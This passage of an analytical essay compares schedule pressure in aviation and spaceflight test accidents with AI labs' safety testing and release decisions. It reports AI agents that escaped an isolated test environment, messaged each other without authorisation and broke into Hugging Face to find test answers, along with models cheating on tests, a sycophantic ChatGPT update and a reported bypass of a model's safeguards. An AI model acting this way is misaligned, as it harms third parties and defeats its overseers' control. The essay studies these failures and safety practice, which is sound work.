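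Schedule pressure before Starliner's crewed launch gets the top grade, "found", because the investigators concluded that it had limited work to reduce risk. Its effect on the decision to accept the thruster problem is graded "inferred", because they mainly blamed other factors for that decision. During the debate about the return, the pressure came chiefly from concern for Starliner's future. NASA acknowledged that its goal of having two providers had influenced decisions "especially during and immediately after the mission". That influence is also graded "found", although it did not determine how the astronauts came home.

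## AI safety tests and release decisions under deadline

NASA's investigators could question the people who had decided to launch Starliner, but outsiders learn about AI releases mostly from company documents and from staff and testers who talk to journalists, often anonymously. Companies choose what they publish, and readers cannot judge what an anonymous source could have seen. An anonymous claim of schedule pressure therefore counts only as "alleged" unless a document or a company representative supports it.

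### How a developer decides on a release

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, run evaluations on a model before releasing it. They compare the results with thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that each company has described in advance, usually in a published safety framework. One of OpenAI's thresholds is the ability to give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. If a model reaches it, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it.

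*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies. Nine frameworks state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. OpenAI's framework has two levels. Models at the "High" level need safeguards before release, and those at the "Critical" level, which covers new kinds of severe threat, also need them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the harm scenarios behind these thresholds. The companies wrote these rules and can change them, although a California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

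The thresholds cover only the most severe dangers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the other checks the company then made on updates to ChatGPT. Staff ran standard tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, along with safety evaluations that could block a launch. Experienced employees talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks". A small number of users then tried the update, and the company compared their reactions with reactions to the existing version. The company used tests for deception and made-up facts mostly to track progress, and the results did not directly block a launch.

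Some companies also let outside organisations test a model before release. Because companies give this access voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side", Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Testers often share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit. They can report what they find, but the developer decides whether to release the model. According to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026, amid doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

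### Reports of shorter tests

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-4o, a model that handles text, speech and images, in May 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarises a Washington Post investigation in which three people said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. The team had about a week to run a new set of tests for catastrophic risks before the launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one anonymous source said. The Post's article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, adds that before the tests began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party.

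The party proves little, because any launch needs planning and OpenAI could have cancelled it. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, provided better evidence. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* reports that the representative told the Post the team had "squeezed" the tests to meet the launch date and was now rethinking its whole approach. The company had no obvious reason to invent this. Schedule pressure on the GPT-4o tests therefore gets the middle grade, "inferred", because the representative confirmed that the date shortened the tests, but nobody has shown that longer ones would have found a danger or changed the decision to launch.

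In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time further. Eight people, including staff and outside testers, said they got "just days" for evaluations that had once taken months. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 and found some of its worrying abilities only after two months. For the new o3 model, they expected less than a week. They also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested a less advanced version than the one it released, or relied on an earlier model's results. Either practice would leave a gap in the tests however long they lasted.

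OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". Automation could explain much of the change, because a computer can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight. But someone has to think of the questions first, and the GPT-4 testers needed two months to notice some of that model's abilities. However, GPT-4 was far ahead of earlier models, and testers who already know what to look for may not need six months.

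OpenAI's answer makes it fairly certain that testing took less time than before, but the reason is disputed. The sources blamed competition, particularly from developers such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, while OpenAI cited better tools. Because the sources were anonymous and no document supports their account, the effect of competition on these tests is "alleged".

In July 2026, some testers similarly complained to Axios that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Their work had also become harder, partly because many models scored so highly on existing hacking tests that the results revealed little. One testing company wanted to build a harder version using unpublished software flaws, but each one can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Models had also become better at recognising tests and cheating on them. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR caught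 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting. When a model cheats, testers need extra time to work out what its score means.

This complaint is also an "alleged" case of schedule pressure. Axios did not name the testers who had lost time or the companies that had cut it. Chan, who spoke on the record, thought the test periods were short because companies grant access voluntarily. A tester who depends on a company's goodwill cannot insist on another two weeks, whether or not the company is in a hurry.

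### The update that testers doubted

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an unusually frank account of the launch decision.

The update combined several changes that had each looked useful when tested alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no launch test for it. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in the small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

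OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The good trial results were weaker evidence than they seemed. People tend to give better ratings to a model that flatters them, so the fault the testers had sensed probably improved the results. OpenAI had also used ratings in training, so the same kind of approval both shaped the model and helped it pass. A longer trial of the same kind might only have collected more approval. OpenAI's remedies were better suited to the problem. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, consider an early trial in which volunteers could comment directly, and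 block launches over behaviour problems even when the numbers looked good.

It is easier to see in hindsight that the testers' doubts deserved more weight. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in about a year, and it did not say in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that caused no trouble. If this happened often, their unease was a poor guide to which updates would cause trouble. Even so, the company could have spent a few days finding out what was bothering them.

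OpenAI mentions no deadline or rival in its account, so this launch does not qualify for even the lowest grade for schedule pressure. A company can override its testers without such pressure because it trusts its measurements more than their judgement.

### The safety test that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it had wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it ran the test without the safeguards that normally stop users from getting help with an attack. It relied on an isolated computing environment to contain the models, but they escaped and searched Hugging Face for the answers to the test. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol played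 a smaller part.

Two later accounts show how much warning OpenAI had: its own *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical report. In the table, "agents" are copies of a model working on separate tasks.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages that the test setup did not allow, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of the response in July did not know how far this had gone |
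| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents put a shared internal service out of action | The security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI had not yet connected it with its own models |
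| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of login credentials | OpenAI began to stop the evaluation runs |

The outage in early July was the company's best opportunity to stop. The evaluations had already halted, and it only had to keep them halted until it understood what the agents had been doing. Instead, the security team dealt with the weaknesses it knew about, and the evaluations restarted. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet. People elsewhere in the company had seen both kinds of behaviour in May, but those in charge of the response did not understand their significance. At Gulfstream, too, the managers who could have stopped the tests had not learned of the G650's rolls.

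The on-call staff's decision on 27 June was less clearly unreasonable. They were watching a test in which models were supposed to attack software, so they expected to see some suspicious activity. That made it especially important to define beforehand what the agents must not do. A simple stop rule would have been to halt the test if any agent reached the internet.

OpenAI also ran these evaluations without the automated monitors that it used on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. These monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It made this estimate after studying the incident, so the monitors it had in early July might not have done as well.

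The test itself encouraged the agents to keep going. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. OpenAI had not given the agents a good way to abandon an impossible task, and the agents that put in the most effort drove most of the intrusion. Limiting the effort allowed for each task might have ended many of these runs before they did any harm.

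OpenAI has since changed its rules on stopping a test. When one of its monitors raises the most serious kind of alert, staff now have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and if they cannot, they are expected to pause the work. In June, by contrast, the evaluation continued because nobody had seen enough reason to stop it. The company says it is also making clearer who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that staff did not always know this in July.

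One press report, reproduced in part in OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race*, connects the breach with competition. More than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter said that OpenAI had used increasingly aggressive training methods in a race with Anthropic to build the best hacking skills. Some of them said that OpenAI had received warnings that this could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. OpenAI's own investigation partly supports this account. It found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions, but it does not attribute this to a race.

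Schedule pressure in the Hugging Face case is therefore "alleged". The sources described a rivalry but gave no date, and none of OpenAI's accounts gives a deadline as the reason for resuming the evaluations in July. No launch depended directly on the main model, because the company did not plan to release it. There was commercial urgency around GPT-5.6 Sol, and the week after OpenAI disclosed its role, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to press for a fast rollout of that model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). His visit came after the test, so it doesn't show why staff let the test continue. More evidence may emerge, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

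Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). These incidents make it harder to blame OpenAI's breach on conditions peculiar to that company. They are consistent with a race that affected every company, but also with the simpler explanation that the models had become better at hacking than their testers expected.

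### Models that companies held back

Companies have also postponed releases and cited safety as the reason. The same three grades can be applied to the evidence for that reason. If the only evidence is the company's own statement, the reason is graded "alleged", because a developer whose model is late for some other reason would still prefer to cite safety.

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI twice postponed publishing the weights of a model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers. The second postponement came on a Friday, a week before the release was due. Altman wrote that the company needed time for more safety tests and did not know how long they would take, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Delays Open Model Release*. He added that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back".

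Altman is right that tests before release matter more when the company cannot correct a mistake afterwards. OpenAI could replace the sycophantic GPT-4o in a day because the model ran on its own servers, but it could not have recalled a model whose weights had been published. The only evidence that safety caused the delay is still Altman's statement, so the claim is "alleged".

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. It did not offer the model to the public, but gave it to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their software. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to add another 70. Officials cited national security, but they also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing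 power to serve both these users and the government. A shortage of computing power would have given the company another reason to limit access. The conclusion that safety was the main reason is therefore an inference. The government's security concern supports Anthropic's account of the danger but does not prove why the company limited access.

The best-documented case of a delayed release is OpenAI's Astra model. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI slowed development and expanded its tests because of this possibility, although it had not shown that Astra was dangerous. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration about the delay.

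Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Monitoring now used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered, though the figure varied widely. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety, and notes that OpenAI's framework had committed the company to pausing at the Critical level.

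It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from that commitment. In August OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach. On 1 September a spokesperson gave the breach more weight, saying that Astra was some weeks late "because everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that the company had then taken extra time to make sure the launch was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). OpenAI had halted some work immediately after the breach, before it decided that Astra might be at the Critical level. A company that had not just suffered an embarrassing break-in might have applied the same rule less strictly.

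Safety is the "inferred" reason for the Astra delay, but the case for it is much stronger than for the 2025 postponement. OpenAI had published the rule beforehand, and following it was expensive. The company regards sales of cyber-defence tools as a critical source of revenue, yet it planned to give Astra's full hacking abilities only to a small group of testers at first, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI wanted to see how the model behaved among these users before opening access more widely.

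### A rule loosened because of rivals

Anthropic had made a similar commitment to stop training if its models' abilities outgrew its means of controlling them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026. In the new version of its policy, Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, Axios reported.

The argument has some merit, since a pause by the most careful company does little good if a careless one takes the lead. But every developer can make it about the others, and a company that accepts it never has to stop alone. Accepting it also shifts the basis for the decision from the model's test results to competitors' actions, which the company knows less about.

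Anthropic's rule change is the clearest written evidence that competition changed a stop rule at an AI company, because Anthropic cited other developers' behaviour as its reason. It gets only the middle grade, "inferred", as a case of schedule pressure because nobody has identified a model that the old rule would have stopped and the new one let through. In August, while OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic said it did not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. That may have been correct, since its safeguards could have been better than OpenAI's, but outsiders had little means of checking.

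OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August. It said that most of the framework dated from 2023, when the dangers were largely theoretical, and that it wanted a broader approach. Experience is a good reason to revise a rule, but OpenAI was revising this one just as it had begun to cost the company money. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such pauses would depend on market pressures and on how hard it was to verify a model's behaviour internally.

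### The government's interventions in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models after release and asked another developer to delay a wider launch. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, on 9 June. Three days later the government barred non-US citizens from using either model. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety, Amazon had reportedly bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to search for security flaws.

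Anthropic called the weakness narrow and argued that it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. The company still worked with the government on a system to detect and block attempts to exploit it. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable, which had been unavailable for less than three weeks, returned the next day.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials reportedly had similar worries about hacking. OpenAI complied but said this kind of government control over access should not become the long-term default.

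The security reason for both interventions is "inferred" because the companies' announcements establish what the government did, but accounts of its reasons come mainly from press reports. This also makes it hard to judge whether the restrictions were proportionate. Withdrawing Fable worldwide was excessive if its weakness was as narrow as Anthropic claimed, but if the weakness was serious, Anthropic's checks before release had missed something that another company found within days.

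The government did not publish the standards it used to stop Fable and later let the model return. Both developers asked for a more consistent process. Several companies had already agreed to let government scientists test their models before release, but those agreements were voluntary. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models and decided not to publish it. Companies briefed on the framework still did not know how long a review would take. A developer that cannot predict the length of a review cannot schedule the right amount of time for it, and may be tempted to make up any shortfall by shortening its own tests.

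### Reserving time for tests

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the company's pause in August. She argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than aim for a delay of any particular length. This is the right aim, but it lets the company that wants to launch decide how much time is enough.

In November, annawang (2026) proposed a more rigid rule in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Legislators would set a minimum waiting period, at first 10 days and perhaps eventually 90. The developer would register each new version of a model with an auditor. Until the period ended, the developer could use that version only for safety tests, even inside the company. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency.

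A fixed period would remove much of the reward for rushing, because a team that finished its tests early would still have to wait. But it would not guarantee that anyone used the time well. Outside testers who share a capped connection, for example, could spend ten days on a model and learn little about it. The period could also become the normal length of a test, even for a model that needed longer.

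Others think the bigger mistake is testing so late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Tests at that stage could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It has a commercial interest because it hopes to become such an evaluator, but the dates support its argument. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of trouble in May, and the main model was never going to reach pre-release testers.

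A waiting period alone would not have prevented the breach either, because the proposal exempts safety tests and the models broke into Hugging Face during one.

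## What the accidents share and how far AI releases resemble them

The table compares the cases. Some have more than one grade because a deadline can affect one step of a test but not the next.

| Case | Deadline or pressure | Departure or omission | Who could have stopped | Evidence on schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Launch already postponed three times | Contractor withdrew its advice not to launch below 53°F | Managers at Thiokol and NASA | Inferred |
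| Chernobyl, 1986 | Maintenance shutdown about to begin | Test at 200 MW instead of 700 or more, margin below 15 rods | Dyatlov | Inferred |
| A330, 1994 | Captain's crowded day, late certification | Maximum thrust instead of the reduced setting, poor briefing | Warner | Found for the briefing, inferred for fatigue, alleged for the program |
| V-22, 2000 | Program behind schedule and over budget | 70 of 103 handling conditions not flown | Program managers | Found for the tests, inferred for the crash |
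| A320, 2008 | Lease about to expire, landing approaching | Low-speed check at about 4,000 feet instead of 10,000 | The captain | Alleged for the lease, inferred for the landing |
| G650, 2011 | Certification due by the end of September | Takeoff tests before analysis of earlier data, pitch limit ignored | Lead engineer, pilots, managers | Found |
| Starliner, 2024 | Constantly renewed launch dates | Crewed launch with thruster faults unexplained | NASA's managers | Found for risk reduction, inferred for the launch |
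| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Date set by OpenAI's leaders | Tests squeezed into about a week | OpenAI's leaders | Inferred |
| o3 tests, 2025 | Competition | Days of testing instead of months | OpenAI's leaders | Alleged |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | None known | Testers' doubts overruled | OpenAI's leaders | None |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Rivalry, but no known date | Tests restarted before anyone understood the agents' behaviour | Security and on-call staff | Alleged |

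### What recurs and what does not

In four cases, investigators found that time pressure had mainly affected preparation: the briefing at Toulouse, the V-22's handling tests, the analysis of the G650's earlier flights and the work to reduce risk on Starliner. They did not find in any case that a deadline had made a crew knowingly exceed a limit during a test. The evidence of time pressure is weaker for the clearest departures from the rules during a test, which were the run at 200 MW at Chernobyl and the A320's check at 4,000 feet.

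This may be partly because managers who cut a test plan leave letters and minutes, while a choice made in a cockpit may leave no record. The crews at Toulouse, Perpignan and Roswell died, so they could not explain their choices. The pattern still makes sense, because preparation is the easiest part of a test to shorten without breaking a rule. The first place to look for the effect of a deadline is probably the work the team left undone in the weeks before the test.

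In several cases people carried on after a result that nobody had properly explained. NASA did so with the O-rings and Starliner's thrusters, Gulfstream with the two rolls, and OpenAI with the outage in July. In a smaller example from the NTSB report, two of Gulfstream's test pilots noticed that, at some weights, the speed for raising the nose was lower with the flaps at 10 degrees than at 20. Less flap gives less lift, so they would have expected the opposite. The lead engineer answered that the speeds were similar to those used in the November tests, which did not explain the difference, but the pilots seemed satisfied.

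The Toulouse and Perpignan crashes do not fit this pattern. Neither crew is known to have had an earlier anomaly to investigate, and both had only seconds or minutes to understand what was happening. A rule about unexplained results would not have helped them, but a rule setting a minimum speed or height might have.

In every case somebody had the authority to stop, but often that person did not know what others knew. In his foreword to the 1992 report on Chernobyl, the IAEA's director general listed poor communication between designers, builders, operators and regulators among the "critical factors" that led to the accident. Warnings also failed to reach the people in charge at Gulfstream and OpenAI. Warner, by contrast, had the authority and the instruments but too much to do.

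### Accidents are a biased sample

None of this shows that deadlines cause accidents. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 test programs, 900 have a pressing deadline. Nine of those 900 end in an accident, as does one of the other 100. The accident rate is 1% in both groups, so the deadline made no difference, but someone who studied only the accidents would find a deadline in nine out of ten.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare Challenger with the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They identify four mechanisms: pressure to produce, reliance on past success, failure of information to reach the people in charge, and the weakening of independent oversight. They chose these disasters because they were well documented by investigators, and they accept that the cases cannot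 show how often such mechanisms end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in all five industries it covered. This suggests that the pattern is common, but it would be a poor predictor of disaster if it were just as common in organisations that never have one.

The NTSB made a narrower claim about Gulfstream, that the company's processes were too weak to offset the pressure of its schedule. This is more plausible than a general claim about deadlines, since Gulfstream had properly investigated an unexpected roll during another fast program, the Gulfstream V. But it is harder to test, because a researcher would need to compare fast and slow programs with both strong and weak checks.

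Hindsight adds to the difficulty, because after a crash the anomaly that mattered stands out from dozens that did not. Some people did recognise the danger at the time. The pilots on the G650's second roll called it a stall before they left the cockpit, and the Kurchatov Institute warned about the RBMK's control rods in 1983. But investigators look for warnings that came true and have no reason to collect false alarms, so nobody knows how much attention such warnings deserved.

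The NTSB found that months after the G650 crash, key people at Gulfstream still misunderstood some details of the aircraft's rolls, including the angle of attack at which they began. This makes it harder to blame individuals for missing the explanation before the crash, but it strengthens the argument for a rule that a team must stop after any unexpected result. To follow that rule, the team only has to notice that a result was unexpected, and it can work out why after stopping.

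Investigators can also settle too early on an explanation. The IAEA's safety advisers later admitted that in 1986 they had found the Soviet account plausible and "made no attempt to generate alternative scenarios", although they did warn at the time that their report was unlikely to be right in every detail. Gulfstream's engineers had treated the rolls in much the same way.

These accidents needed both a design fault and the conditions that exposed it. A sceptic could argue that the design faults were the main cause, since the crew at Chernobyl could have shut the reactor down with better control rods, and a pitch limit in the A330's altitude capture mode might have saved Warner's crew. Because both the fault and the conditions were necessary, dividing the blame into percentages makes little sense. It is more useful to ask whether extra time would have removed the fault.

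Extra time probably would not have helped at Chernobyl, because the designers had already had more than two years. A day's delay at Toulouse would have given the crew a rested captain and a better briefing, but it would not have changed the software. The case for extra time is strongest at Gulfstream, which already had the data to work out both the true stall angle near the ground and the correct takeoff speeds. Either calculation could have prevented the crash, and the NTSB pointed out that the team did not need to know the stall angle as long as it got the takeoff speeds right.

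### A comparison that could show an effect

To isolate the effect of a deadline, researchers need one that applies to some decisions but not to similar ones, for reasons unrelated to how difficult the decisions are. Holidays come close to meeting this condition. Cohen and colleagues found that American regulators approved more drugs in the week before Thanksgiving than in other weeks outside December, and that those drugs later had more reports of adverse effects. Neither pattern appeared that week in Europe, where few people celebrate the holiday. Approvals also rose before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the United States or Europe, although the researchers had no safety data from Asia.

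When December's share of the year's approvals rose by nine percentage points, American reports of adverse effects per drug approved that month rose by about 10%. An effect that grows with the workload is more convincing than a single difference between months, though the researchers could not see how many applications were waiting.

A similar study of flight tests would need a register of every anomaly, including the harmless ones. It would record how close the deadline was, whether the team paused and what happened next. The most useful entries would come from programs whose deadlines moved for outside reasons, such as a change in the regulator's timetable.

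Nobody could yet do such a study for AI, because researchers would need to know how long each model was tested and how many serious faults were found afterwards. California's law requires large developers to publish the results of their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It does not require them to publish how long the tests took, though they could do so with almost no effort.

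Experiments avoid the problem of selection but are less realistic. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examined whether people's choices between safe and unsafe development depended on the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race. As its title states, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. This suggests that a rival's lead may matter more than a deadline, which fits Anthropic's stated reason for loosening its commitment to stop training. But a game lacks a real company's lawyers, safety team and reputation to protect.

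### Where AI development resembles the test programs

AI companies, like aircraft manufacturers, often set a date before they have the test results, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Nearly every project does this, so the resemblance matters only if a bad result cannot change the date. A bad result can sometimes change the date at OpenAI, which delayed Astra by some weeks.

AI developers also judge their own tests. Barkett and colleagues compare this with the certification of the 737 MAX, in which Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on the FAA's behalf and FAA managers overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns. The comparison is fair but understates the problem with AI, because Boeing's employees were applying the government's rules, whereas an AI developer usually writes the standard itself. "Erosion" is also the wrong word for what has happened to oversight of AI, since there was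 very little to begin with and state legislators have recently been adding some.

The regulator's absence from development is probably the closest parallel. The A330 and the G650 crashed during developmental tests, and the FAA had no formal authority over Gulfstream's tests. OpenAI's models likewise broke into Hugging Face during the company's own evaluations. But an aircraft must pass certification before it carries passengers, while AI models face no equivalent examination. The American government's interventions in June 2026 followed no published standard.

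People at AI companies have also explained anomalies away, as OpenAI's on-call staff arguably did with the security alert in June. Barkett and colleagues add that each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next one. They recommend treating earlier releases as precedent rather than proof and demanding new evidence for every generation. This is good advice if the next model is much more capable, because experience with a weaker one may be a poor guide to how it will behave.

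Barkett and colleagues go too far when they claim that the burden of proof in AI has shifted just as it did at NASA. OpenAI slowed Astra's development without proof that the model was dangerous, so doubt was a reason to hold back. This is only one case, and doubt did not stop the GPT-4o update, but the claim needs more evidence about particular decisions than they offer.

### Where the comparison is weaker

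AI has few validated limits. An engineer can measure a stall angle, but a threshold such as "meaningful help" in making a weapon depends on judgement, and nobody knows how much margin lies beyond it. It is therefore hard to say that an AI company has exceeded its limits as the Chernobyl crew did, but this does not make the tests safer. Gulfstream predicted its stall angle to a tenth of a degree and was still wrong by about two degrees, so even measurable limits can be unreliable. A team with no reliable limit has more reason to move in small steps and stop when something surprises it.

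Other industries use safety cases to deal with hazards that no single number can measure. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers are supposed to maintain them throughout a system's life. The paper draws the parallel with AI cautiously and treats frontier AI as safety-critical only in some uses. A safety case would at least make a developer write down which evidence supports a release, so that a reviewer could find the gaps. It would not have prevented the Gulfstream crash if the engineers had based the argument on the wrong stall angle and nobody had checked it.

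Another difference is that companies can withdraw some models, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. This justifies shorter tests for faults that do limited harm before someone notices them, but companies cannot withdraw published weights. Relying on withdrawal also assumes that the danger begins at release, which Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, disputes. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote, according to Axios. He expects a capable model with the wrong goals to do damage during training or internal tests. Whatever the models' goals were, the Hugging Face breach supports him on the timing, and it suggests that an evaluation, like a test flight, can itself be dangerous.

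Automation makes AI tests faster, but interpreting the results is still slow, as it was at Gulfstream, where collecting data was quick but the analysis took months. Running a test faster does not make its scores more informative. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a test, the companies may have trained their models on it.

The strongest of the four objections is that delay can also do harm. A later release may keep a useful tool from people who need it, or leave a less careful rival ahead. Drug approval raises the same problem. Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and Europe, but they could not count the patients whom earlier approval had helped. If regulators are generally too cautious, rushing might do more good than harm.

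But their answer to this objection also applies to AI. If drug reviews are too strict, regulators should relax them openly for every drug, not just for those that happen to come up in December. Similarly, an AI company that thinks its tests take too long should shorten them for all comparable models and explain why, rather than give less testing to whichever model is closest to its launch date.

### The state laws

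Three American states have turned parts of the investigators' advice into law. California was first, enacting SB 53 in September 2025. New York requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Both states define it as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's governor signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with the first requirement for an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

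| Requirement | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois audit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statements from 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time to report an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
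| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Minimum testing time before release | None | None | None |

### The remedies and their AI counterparts

The usual advice after a test accident is to set stop rules before the next test. Most large AI developers already have something similar in their safety frameworks. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, and to comply with it. A company that ignores its own framework now risks a civil penalty.

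But the company can still change the thresholds, and it has 30 days to publish any material change and the reasons for it. Read literally, this could let a developer loosen a threshold, release a model and publish the explanation a few weeks later. The V-22's managers similarly reduced their tests without breaking a rule. Publishing the reasons at least gives critics something to examine, which the V-22's pilots never had.

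A hold after any unexplained anomaly is less common. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule comes closest, but covers only the most serious alerts from its monitors. Gulfstream's rule after the crash was broader, covering any behaviour the engineers had not predicted. The difference matters because neither the G650's rolls nor OpenAI's outage in July looked like an emergency.

The state laws require developers to report certain incidents but do not require a pause, and they define an incident narrowly. Three of California's four categories involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. New York has a similar exception, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency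 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

It is unclear whether these definitions would cover another breach like the one at Hugging Face. The agents got around restrictions during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. The definitions would miss most small anomalies like those that preceded the G650 crash. Barkett and colleagues propose an anonymous, no-fault reporting system like the one American aviation uses, which would be better suited to collecting them. New York's shorter deadline also helps. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says developers must report once they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, without waiting for proof.

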